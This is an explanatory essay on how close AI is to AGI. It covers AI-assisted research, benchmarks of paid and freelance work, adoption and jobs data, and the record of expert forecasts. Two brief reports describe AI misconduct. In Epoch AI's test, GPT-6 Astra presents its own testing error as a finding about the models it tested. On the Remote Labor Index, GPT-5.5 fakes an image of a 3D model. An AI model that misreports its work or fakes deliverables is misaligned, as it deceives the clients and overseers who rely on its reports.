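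The amount of code a company produces is a poor guide to the speed of its research. Kwa, the lead author of METR's time-horizon paper, examined how growth in Anthropic's code output might translate into faster research, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Faster coding speeds up only part of a project. If coding was half the work on every project and AI makes it instant, researchers can finish only twice as many projects, so they should produce only twice as much code. A company that produces five times as much must be using code differently. It may be replacing careful thought with many quick experiments, which could be a real gain, or it may be testing far more ideas while finding good ones about as often as before.

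Asking staff how much faster they work is no more reliable. METR (2026) criticised a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own earlier research showing that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

Random assignment avoids many of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group worked than people without AI. The result is also limited to a task with a clear score. Still, if people using newer models keep gaining this much over people using slightly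 older ones, AI's contribution to such work is growing quickly.

None of this means that AI can take over the whole process. In September, METR was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. New evidence may not settle the argument soon, because experts often interpret the same results differently. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes this disagreement at a workshop on the subject.

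### Checkable and open-ended work

Many people explain these mixed results by saying that AI excels at checkable tasks and lags in open-ended research. This makes sense because developers can use a reliable check to reward correct answers in training, and agents can use it later to discard failed attempts. Open-ended research has no such check, since researchers must also choose the question and decide what would count as an answer.

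If this explanation is right, AI should make its most impressive discoveries where a proof checker or something similar exists, and it has. Agents should also do the engineering of a research project well but make poor decisions about what to pursue, which fairly describes the two rejected papers. On research tasks with a numerical target, AI should do about as well as it does in mathematics, and on some it does. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and Kirgis and colleagues cite a project by the same company in which agents beat its human baseline.

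InnovationEval fits this explanation less well, because the models did badly even though Epoch could score every method. The explanation may still hold if it accounts for the time and compute each check takes. An agent can test a step of a formal proof in seconds or minutes and get a definite answer. To test a training method, it has to train a model, which may take many GPU-hours, and then work out whether a small gain is real or due to chance. If one trial takes 30 GPU-hours, a budget of 3,000 allows a hundred trials. On this account, whether a task can be scored matters less than how many reliable results an agent can get within its compute budget.

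The mathematical results also pose a problem for a simple version of the explanation. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not whether it is worth taking. Someone or something had to choose promising lemmas, abandon bad approaches and see how the Euler result could help with Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's staff made some of those choices, but they can't have made them for 10,000 agents, so the models must have some research judgement, at least in mathematics. It is unclear how far that judgement carries over to other fields.

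Budgets and models differed enormously too, so the comparison is far from clean.

| | Navier–Stokes | InnovationEval | Unpublished papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | An internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8, with one run by GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Resources | About 10,000 agents and millions of dollars | 3,000 GPU-hours per model | Six days and $3,000 of model use per run |
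| How to check an attempt | A proof checker | Train a model and score it, with random variation | Expert judgement |
| Outcome | Solved | Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved none | Both rejected |

OpenAI spent several thousand times as much on Navier–Stokes as either agent running on Opus 4.8 spent on its paper. Those agents left more than half their budgets unused, so a larger budget alone wouldn't have helped them. But thousands of agents that pursue different approaches and share what they learn might not get stuck on one bad idea as a single agent does. Nobody outside the laboratories seems to have tried that on an open-ended question with a model as strong as the one OpenAI used, so part of the gap may come from cheaper runs and older models.

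Open-ended work could also become checkable. In the shadow evaluations, one of the agents' AI reviewers, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance. Its reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts. If AI could judge research reliably, developers could reward models for good research in training, much as they now reward correct proofs. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Another AI reviewing tool gave both papers favourable verdicts, which the agents relied on too heavily. A test of whether AI reviewers can judge research would need to include good papers as well as bad ones.

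On balance the explanation holds up, if "checkable" means cheap and reliable to check. The ideas missing for AGI are harder to check than theorems but easier than open-ended papers. Researchers could score a new method of continual learning, for instance by measuring how well a model does after a year of changing work. But each trial would be slow and expensive, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. More computing power would allow more trials. If a convincing trial costs $1 million, a company could run a thousand for $1 billion, which is small next to OpenAI's plans for $1.4 trillion of computing. Its models would still have to propose ideas good enough for at least one of the thousand trials to succeed.

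### Measuring the change

Several groups are trying to measure how much of AI research AI systems can do. Each measure has a weakness that the others partly make up for.

| Measure | Result so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a human method's gain that models can match without seeing it | 15% for the better of two models | Covers a single method |
| Papers that the original authors would accept | None of two | Slow, and the graders know that AI wrote the papers |
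| Speed-up in a randomised trial | 1.8 times, Fable 5 against Opus 4.6 | One task with a clear score |
| Code changes that people must steer or contribute to | About 88% at Google DeepMind | A trivial change counts as much as an important one |
| Speed of a laboratory's overall progress | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic, no significant change at Google DeepMind | Outsiders can't check the evidence |

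Epoch AI has proposed a broader list of more than sixty tasks, in six categories, that together make up the work of an AI company's researchers. It rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Tracking the ratings over time would show whether AI is advancing on every kind of task or only on coding and routine experiments. The ratings are judgements, and Epoch describes the list as a first attempt. METR (2026) also combines tasks, testing models on a speed contest with a clear score and on how well they judge conceptual arguments.

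Larger benchmarks are on the way, but some will mainly measure what AI already does well. OpenRSI, a project involving several universities, plans to have agents improve real training recipes, using up to about 20,000 GPU-hours per run, and to use fixed automatic checks to score them against recipes written by people. High scores would show that agents can carry out compute-intensive optimisation, which would be useful to know after InnovationEval, but would be little evidence of how well they choose research questions.

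More shadow evaluations would inform that choice. Suppose twenty teams lent their unpublished questions. If agents could write an acceptable paper 10% of the time, the chance of six or more acceptances would be about 1%. If they could do it half the time, it would be about 98%. Twenty papers would therefore be enough to distinguish these two success rates clearly, and at $3,000 each the model use would cost only $60,000. Experts' time is scarcer, because each review takes days.

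Outsiders could also track which ideas other people adopt. In October 2024, human researchers in the small-model speed contest introduced Muon, a new method of adjusting a network's weights, and cut the training time by 21%. Rival laboratories have no reason to adopt a method as a favor to its inventor, so if they began to use one that an AI system had proposed and tested largely by itself, that would be better evidence of original AI research than any figure a company publishes about its own staff.

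## What AI's performance in paid work shows

Employers also test AI when they decide whether to use it or hire people. OpenAI's charter sets an economic standard for AGI, and Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reported that the company thought GPT-6 Astra probably marked the beginning of AGI. Sceptics object that if AGI were close, companies would already be using AI for much of their paid work, because the first to do so would save money and its competitors would have to follow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, acknowledged in October that AI has had no large effect on employment or GDP. The usual reply is that useful technologies spread slowly, however capable they are.

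### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, developed this reply into a general view of AI. Both are computer scientists at Princeton, and Kapoor co-authored the study in which experts rejected two AI-written papers. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They use the phrase to describe today's AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. They argue against the view of AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent.

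Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products, such as an AI code editor. Diffusion is the spread of those products. Narayanan divides diffusion into early adoption, when individuals might build simple apps with AI, and adaptation, when people change what they do to suit the technology. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind, because institutions and regulators slow it.

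Electric motors show how long adaptation can take. Factory owners could buy electric power from the 1880s, but many at first just replaced the steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts. As the economist Paul David described in 1990, the big gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benchmark scores measure progress in methods and are a poor guide to economic effects. They also argue that AGI is not a milestone, because no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects.

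The comparison with electricity works better for tools than for AGI. Owners had to rebuild factories around electric motors, but a company doesn't have to reorganise itself to hire another accountant. A system that matched capable humans at nearly all cognitive tasks could read manuals, ask colleagues and learn local procedures, as a new employee does. Licensing, liability and customers' trust would still slow its adoption, perhaps for years in medicine or law, but much less in advertising or web design. *AI is not normal technology* makes a different objection, that gradual effects at first wouldn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies.

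Slow adoption so far fits both views. If its probability were 0.8 under the engineering view and 0.9 under the research view, it would lower someone's confidence in the engineering view from 50% to only 47%. Tests that give AI a complete job and the means to do it are more informative, because the results don't depend on how fast companies adopt AI.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI ran such a test on tasks its own staff do. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and experiment design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had about the same context as a new hire, with its own workspace and Google account. Each model got one attempt at each task and no human help.

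Epoch graded the models' work against the standards it applies to its employees, with 100% meaning that it could safely hand over the task. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure because a manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart.

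In November, Hong reported on six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes it harder for them to correct themselves.

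The 17-point gap shows that general test scores only loosely track usefulness in a particular workplace. The other model may do better at other kinds of work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, though they found it weak at software engineering.

The result "no task fully met" also makes AI's performance sound worse than it is. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes every task that AI masters, only tasks that AI hasn't mastered will remain. Epoch could show progress better by also counting the tasks it has removed.

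Supporters of the research view would have expected most of these faults, which resemble those in the two rejected papers. But Anthropic's score rose from 65% to 82% between one version of Fable and the next, while OpenAI's score did not rise. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's gain is more like the steady improvement that supporters of the engineering view expect.

### Complete freelance and office projects

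The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It consists of 240 projects, such as product animations, floor plans and musical arrangements, that freelancers had completed for clients on the platform Upwork. The projects took people 29 hours on average, and clients paid about $600 per project. According to Scale Labs, the index excludes physical work and projects that required direct contact with the client. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

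The highest success rate of any agent rose from 2.5% of projects when the index launched in October 2025 to 4.17% by June 2026. That month, a researcher at Scale AI, which helped develop the index, said that agents could do parts of a project but not reliably the whole. She expected no rapid improvement, according to 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026). Within a month, Claude Fable 5 had succeeded on 38 of the 240 projects (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

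Each agent had a good working setup, with more than 30 professional programs on its computer, up to 24 hours per project and a fast chip when it needed one. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. These improvements account for some of the rise in scores since launch. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8, which had the same kind of setup. But Fable's budget was also three times as large, at $150 per project, because the model costs more to run.

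If every attempt used the full $150, a success rate of 15.8% would mean each success cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), well above the $600 that clients had paid people. The cost would fall to $600 at a success rate of 25% and to $300 at 50%, not counting any payment for checking the results. Checking is also hard to automate. An AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model, and a client would discover this only by opening the model itself.

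Newer tests of office work show a similar gap between mostly right and acceptable.

| Test | Work | Leading models' average score | Share fully acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Its own research, design and data tasks | 82% for the best model | None |
| Revenue Bench, December 2026 | 36 sales tasks | 85% to 91% for most | About 30% |
| DAYJOB: Tax, October 2026 | 50 tax assignments | — | 10.8% of attempts |
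| Remote Labor Index, July 2026 | 240 freelance projects | — | 15.8% |

The sales figures come from EconoTimes' *Rox’s Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%*. An attempt at the tax test passes if it meets at least 95% of the grading criteria. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives the example of a woman who had moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't warn her that she would lose the break if the sale was delayed past about the end of August 2027. A good accountant would have mentioned that without being asked. Companies designed both tests, and Surge AI sells training data, so it benefits when models turn out to need more training.

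Because errors compound, a model can have a low completion rate even when it is close to completing most jobs. A model that meets each of eleven independent requirements 90% of the time will complete only 31% of jobs, but at 98% it would complete 80%. Supporters of the engineering view can therefore expect completion rates to stay low for a while and then rise quickly. This assumes that the remaining errors are ordinary slips. If the model fails because it misses requirements the client forgot to mention, general improvements in reliability may not help.

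Results also depend heavily on how well specified the work is. OpenAI's GDPval test uses tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing, and supplies all the necessary information. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reported that GPT-5.2 Pro matched or beat professionals on 74% of these tasks when the best score on the Remote Labor Index was still 4%. They argue that even top scores on such tests wouldn't mean AI could do whole jobs, because a real worker asks questions, gets feedback and has to know the company's policies. They expect workers to spend more time delegating and checking. On the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, a host argued that much office work is coordination between people, which a machine can't replace by writing a report. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* reported that OpenAI published no GDPval result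 for Astra, although GDPval is one of the company's most direct tests of the economic work in its definition of AGI.

The Remote Labor Index is the most useful of these tests for tracking progress. The odds of success rose about sevenfold in eight months, from 0.026 to 0.188, doubling roughly every three months. At that pace, the best agent would complete half the projects early in 2027. This estimate is probably too optimistic because the setup also improved. A best rate still below 30% at the end of 2027, with newer models and equally good conditions, would support the research view. If that result had a 10% chance on the engineering view and a 40% chance on the research view, it would raise someone's confidence in the research view from 50% to 80%.

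### Revenue and use

Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026, and that Anthropic's alone had reached about $65 billion by September. That was more than most forecasters had expected. The combined figure is only about a third of 1% of US GDP, though the customers are spread around the world. Revenue understates how much work AI does, since AI is often much cheaper than a person. If customers pay a tenth of what the same work would have cost in wages, $100 billion in sales represents $1 trillion of work. Nobody knows the real ratio, and people also use AI for things they would never have paid anyone to do.

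Growth this fast is somewhat more likely if the engineering view is right. This evidence is not very strong, because LeCun, Sutton and many others who doubt that language models will become AGI agree that the models are valuable.

AI use at work is widespread but often limited. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit from AI stayed at 37%.

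Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted roughly this pattern, and people on either side of the argument about AGI could have too. But slow adoption alone doesn't easily explain why more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI. Programming and writing are among the things models do best, so capability probably affects how fast firms adopt AI, although these firms also have more staff who know how to use it.

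### Productivity and jobs

Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November. That was at the low end of its range over the past two years. If AI were already doing most economically valuable work, the figure should be much higher. But some workers could still be benefiting greatly. If the 16% of employees who use AI daily became 20% more productive, output per hour across the economy would rise by about 3%. Spread over three years, that would be about one percentage point a year, and ordinary variation could hide much of it. The statistics also miss some of the AI boom. Epoch AI estimates that they understate US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out value created by chip designers without factories, mainly Nvidia.

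Studies disagree about how much AI has affected young people's employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause, such as a weak economy.

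These findings can be reconciled. Employers can hire fewer beginners without dismissing anyone, so a fall in hiring may take years to show up in total employment. How much AI contributes is uncertain and may differ between countries.

Freelance work changes faster, because clients can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Freelancers' prices became a better predictor of who got hired, and their education, experience and ratings became worse ones. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects, so some demand has moved rather than disappeared.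 Demand fell even though the best agents at the time could complete fewer than one in twenty of the Upwork projects in the Remote Labor Index. Clients may have been using AI to do part of the work themselves, which requires a much less capable system than replacing a freelancer does.

Both views are consistent with AI taking over the well-defined tasks that companies often give to beginners, so a fall in junior jobs would be little help in deciding between them. A sustained fall in jobs for experienced staff would help more, especially if companies had AI decide what work to do and judge whether it was good enough.

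## Predictions from both sides and how they have fared

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Both predictions were wrong by decades. Simon and Allen Newell had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, until 1997.

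In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away, regardless of the decade in which they were made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. A date about twenty years away is soon enough to interest people, but few will remember to check it.

This record is weaker evidence for the research view than it looks, though people who hold that view often cite it. Until somebody builds AGI, every predicted date that passes counts as a failure and everyone who said "not yet" is right, and this would be true even in the last year before AGI arrived.

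Laplace's rule of succession gives a neutral way to use the record. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After *n* years without AGI, the chance of getting it within the next *m* years is

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

Counting from 1956, when the field got its name, *n* is 70, so the chance for the next five years is 5/76, or about 7%. The rule gives the 1960s the same weight as the 2020s and ignores the enormous growth in computing power, so 7% is at most a starting point to adjust for other evidence.

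### Surveys of researchers

Researchers have been answering questions about dates for more than a decade. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll from 2012 and 2013. Grace and colleagues compare their 2023 survey with similar ones from 2016 and 2022, and Todd describes a survey from December 2024 whose results appeared in 2026. The most recent dates are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). They come from a standing panel that includes experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events.

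| Asked | Sample | Event | Even odds by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 AI researchers and theorists | Machines do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 | 27 to 37 |
| 2016 | 352 researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 researchers | The same | 2060 | 38 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 researchers, of whom 1,714 got this question | The same | 2047 | 24 |
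| October 2023 | 774 others from the same survey | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | More than 1,000 researchers | AI solves a major open mathematics problem | about 2054 | 30 |
| April–May 2026 | Expert panel | AI beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | 24 |
| April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047 | 21 |

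The expected date for machines doing every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the following year, which included the launch of ChatGPT. The distance fell from 45 years to 24, so AGI has not always been twenty years away in these surveys. Excluding the occupation question, the three most recent dates for human-level AI fall within Armstrong and Sotala's range of 15 to 25 years. Most forecasts from people who hold the engineering view fall outside it because they put AGI at most a few years away.

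The 2023 sample was large but partly self-selected. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers wrote to 18,459 working addresses and offered $50, and 15% replied. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average person contacted.

The wording of the question affected the forecasts more than who replied. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and asked others for the probability that machines would do so within a set number of years. The first group's answers put the 50% date in 2040, 17 years away, and the second group's put it in 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the full spread of answers and pooling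 the task and occupation questions, which would give a date between 2047 and 2116.

The spread is wide enough to include much of the engineering view. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people by 2027. People who cite 2047 as evidence that experts don't expect early AGI usually leave out the 10% chance.

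When researchers were asked again about 18 tasks for which they had forecast dates in 2016, they gave later dates for 15. They also became more pessimistic about automating the work of truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons, but expected the work of AI researchers to be automated sooner. LeCun's distinction between language and the physical world would predict that pattern.

The panel's 2050 date is conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then asked when, assuming that happens. The median expert gave an 80% chance of it happening and, if it does, a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%, which puts even odds at around 2057, though multiplying two medians is only approximate. The definition also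 requires the system to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

Unlike the AAAI survey on scaling, all these surveys asked about dates, but they didn't ask what kind of work remained.

### Scoring the recent forecasts

The mathematics question is the only one in the table that has already been settled. Researchers expected AI to solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list around 2054, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months after the survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reported a better forecast from a second group, whose median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, such a problem by 2040.

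Researchers had expected the mathematics problem to be solved at about the same time as AGI, and they were wrong by 28 years. That error should reduce confidence in their other dates, but how much depends on why they were wrong. People who see AGI as a near engineering problem can conclude that researchers underestimate AI generally and that AGI will arrive well before 2047. People who see it as a distant research goal can conclude that famous theorems were easier for machines than anyone thought, and that solving them reveals little about other tasks. The second explanation is plausible because proofs are unusually easy to check, but few people offered it before the proofs appeared.

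In October 2026, Todd scored a wider set of forecasts covering about eighteen months. Nearly everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, AI experts came closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted within six months took six to eighteen months.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results of a separate exercise covering only 2025. Its 421 participants were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030. The table combines examples from both exercises.

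| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | The 421 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), end of 2025 | The 421 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contest tasks (Cybench), end of 2025 | The 421 | 62% | 82% |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | The 421 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
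| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | The 421 | 2% | about 0.6% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most of the panel | about 3 hours | Passed in the spring |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

Todd includes his own mistakes. He had given a 7% chance of AI solving a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between it and the older, slower trend. The faster trend continued. He also misread low scores. When a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, though it looks much smaller.

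Forecasts on METR's tests went out of date almost immediately. While the panel was still answering, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, already within the range that experts had expected for the end of the year. The experts gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, and superforecasters gave the same odds for 2028. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings from 3.1 hours, which would take five to ten months at the doubling times METR has found. On the recent trend, models would get there by early 2027.

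These results favour people who expected fast progress, but there are several reasons not to read too much into them. Anyone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate after eighteen months of unusually rapid progress. The outcomes are also correlated, because a better model raises most scores at once. Most of the questions concern tasks that a program can check, and few people who see AGI as a distant research goal expected AI to stall on those. Sarma and colleagues also point out that almost no forecasts about AGI itself have resolved, so nobody can have a track record on it.

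In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 forecast the year's results about as accurately as people who expected this later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about AGI, because some think the tests measure progress towards it and others don't. Accuracy over one year therefore gives little reason to prefer anyone's date for AGI.

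### The sceptics' record

Gary Marcus made one of the clearest sceptical mistakes. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's progress in mathematics, and Todd reports that Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Within fifteen months AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem and, by Todd's account, hundreds of other important open problems. ARC Prize expected people to keep beating AI at working out unfamiliar games, and that prediction failed just as quickly.

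Sceptics did better at predicting what AI would do in the world. Marcus predicted at the start of 2025 that AGI wouldn't arrive that year and that AI agents would be hyped but unreliable. By most people's standards, both predictions were right. Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. These successes are weak evidence for the research view, because many people who expect AGI soon made the same predictions.

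Optimists' best-known deadlines have a poor record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small online tracker, had settled five of the eleven forecasts it listed by September. The one success was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The four failures were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by late 2025, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025.

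A success rate of one in five seems to contradict Todd, who found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. Much of the difference arises because the tracker covers the most prominent claims and counts near misses as failures. Amodei's forecast was wrong for 2025, but by October 2026 AI was writing most of the production code at Google DeepMind. Hinton's forecast was much further off, since hospitals still employ radiologists a decade after he made it.

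OpenAI announced its March 2028 deadline for an autonomous researcher 29 months in advance. Under Todd's rule, the work would take one to three times that long, finishing between March 2028 and early 2033. Todd derived the rule from much shorter forecasts, so it may not apply to one this long.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project is a small research group that forecasts advanced AI. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond any human's, within about two and a half years. Many newspapers took 2027 to be the group's confident prediction. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that 2027 was its single most likely year, and that the date by which it gave even odds was later.

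The table follows Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a higher standard than matching a capable person.

| Date | Kokotajlo's even odds | Lifland's even odds | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | — |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland cited corrections to the group's model and evidence that AI tools slowed some programmers down. |
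| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Progress was slower than in the scenario, and a new model gave later dates. |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | METR's time horizons were growing faster, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed them. |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Two new forecasting methods gave similar dates. |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. |

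Both forecasters had previously expected much later dates. Kokotajlo's forecasts in 2018 implied even odds by around 2070, and Lifland's date in 2021 was 2060, partly because Lifland assumed that people who work on AI safety are biased towards early dates.

The delay in 2025 came partly from checking the scenario against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, something the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three. They later raised the figure to 75%, and by August it was between 70% and 90%. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

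AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how much depends on a few inputs. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for METR's horizons from 5.5 months to four. He also reduced the horizon at which he expects AI to replace a company's programmers, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, at 80% success. In April 2026 the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. With a working year of 2,000 hours, a simple extrapolation gives

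log₂(6,000 / 1.5) × 5.5 months ≈ 66 months

with the old inputs, and

log₂(2,000 / 1.5) × 4 months ≈ 42 months

with the new ones. Those two changes bring the date forward by two years. METR's data supported the first. The second was a judgement that Kokotajlo made after seeing what Opus 4.6 could do, and other people could reasonably have left the requirement alone. (The group's own model is more complicated, and Kokotajlo's date for this milestone moved by about a year and a half.)

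In August the group added a method that depends less on that choice. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The method assumes that uplift minus one, which is zero when there is no speed-up, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed to replace programmers at 20. On those estimates, uplift minus one would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, reaching the threshold in spring 2028.

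Three months later, Lifland and colleagues sharply shortened their forecasts. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. By their definition, this is the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration it estimated at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4%.

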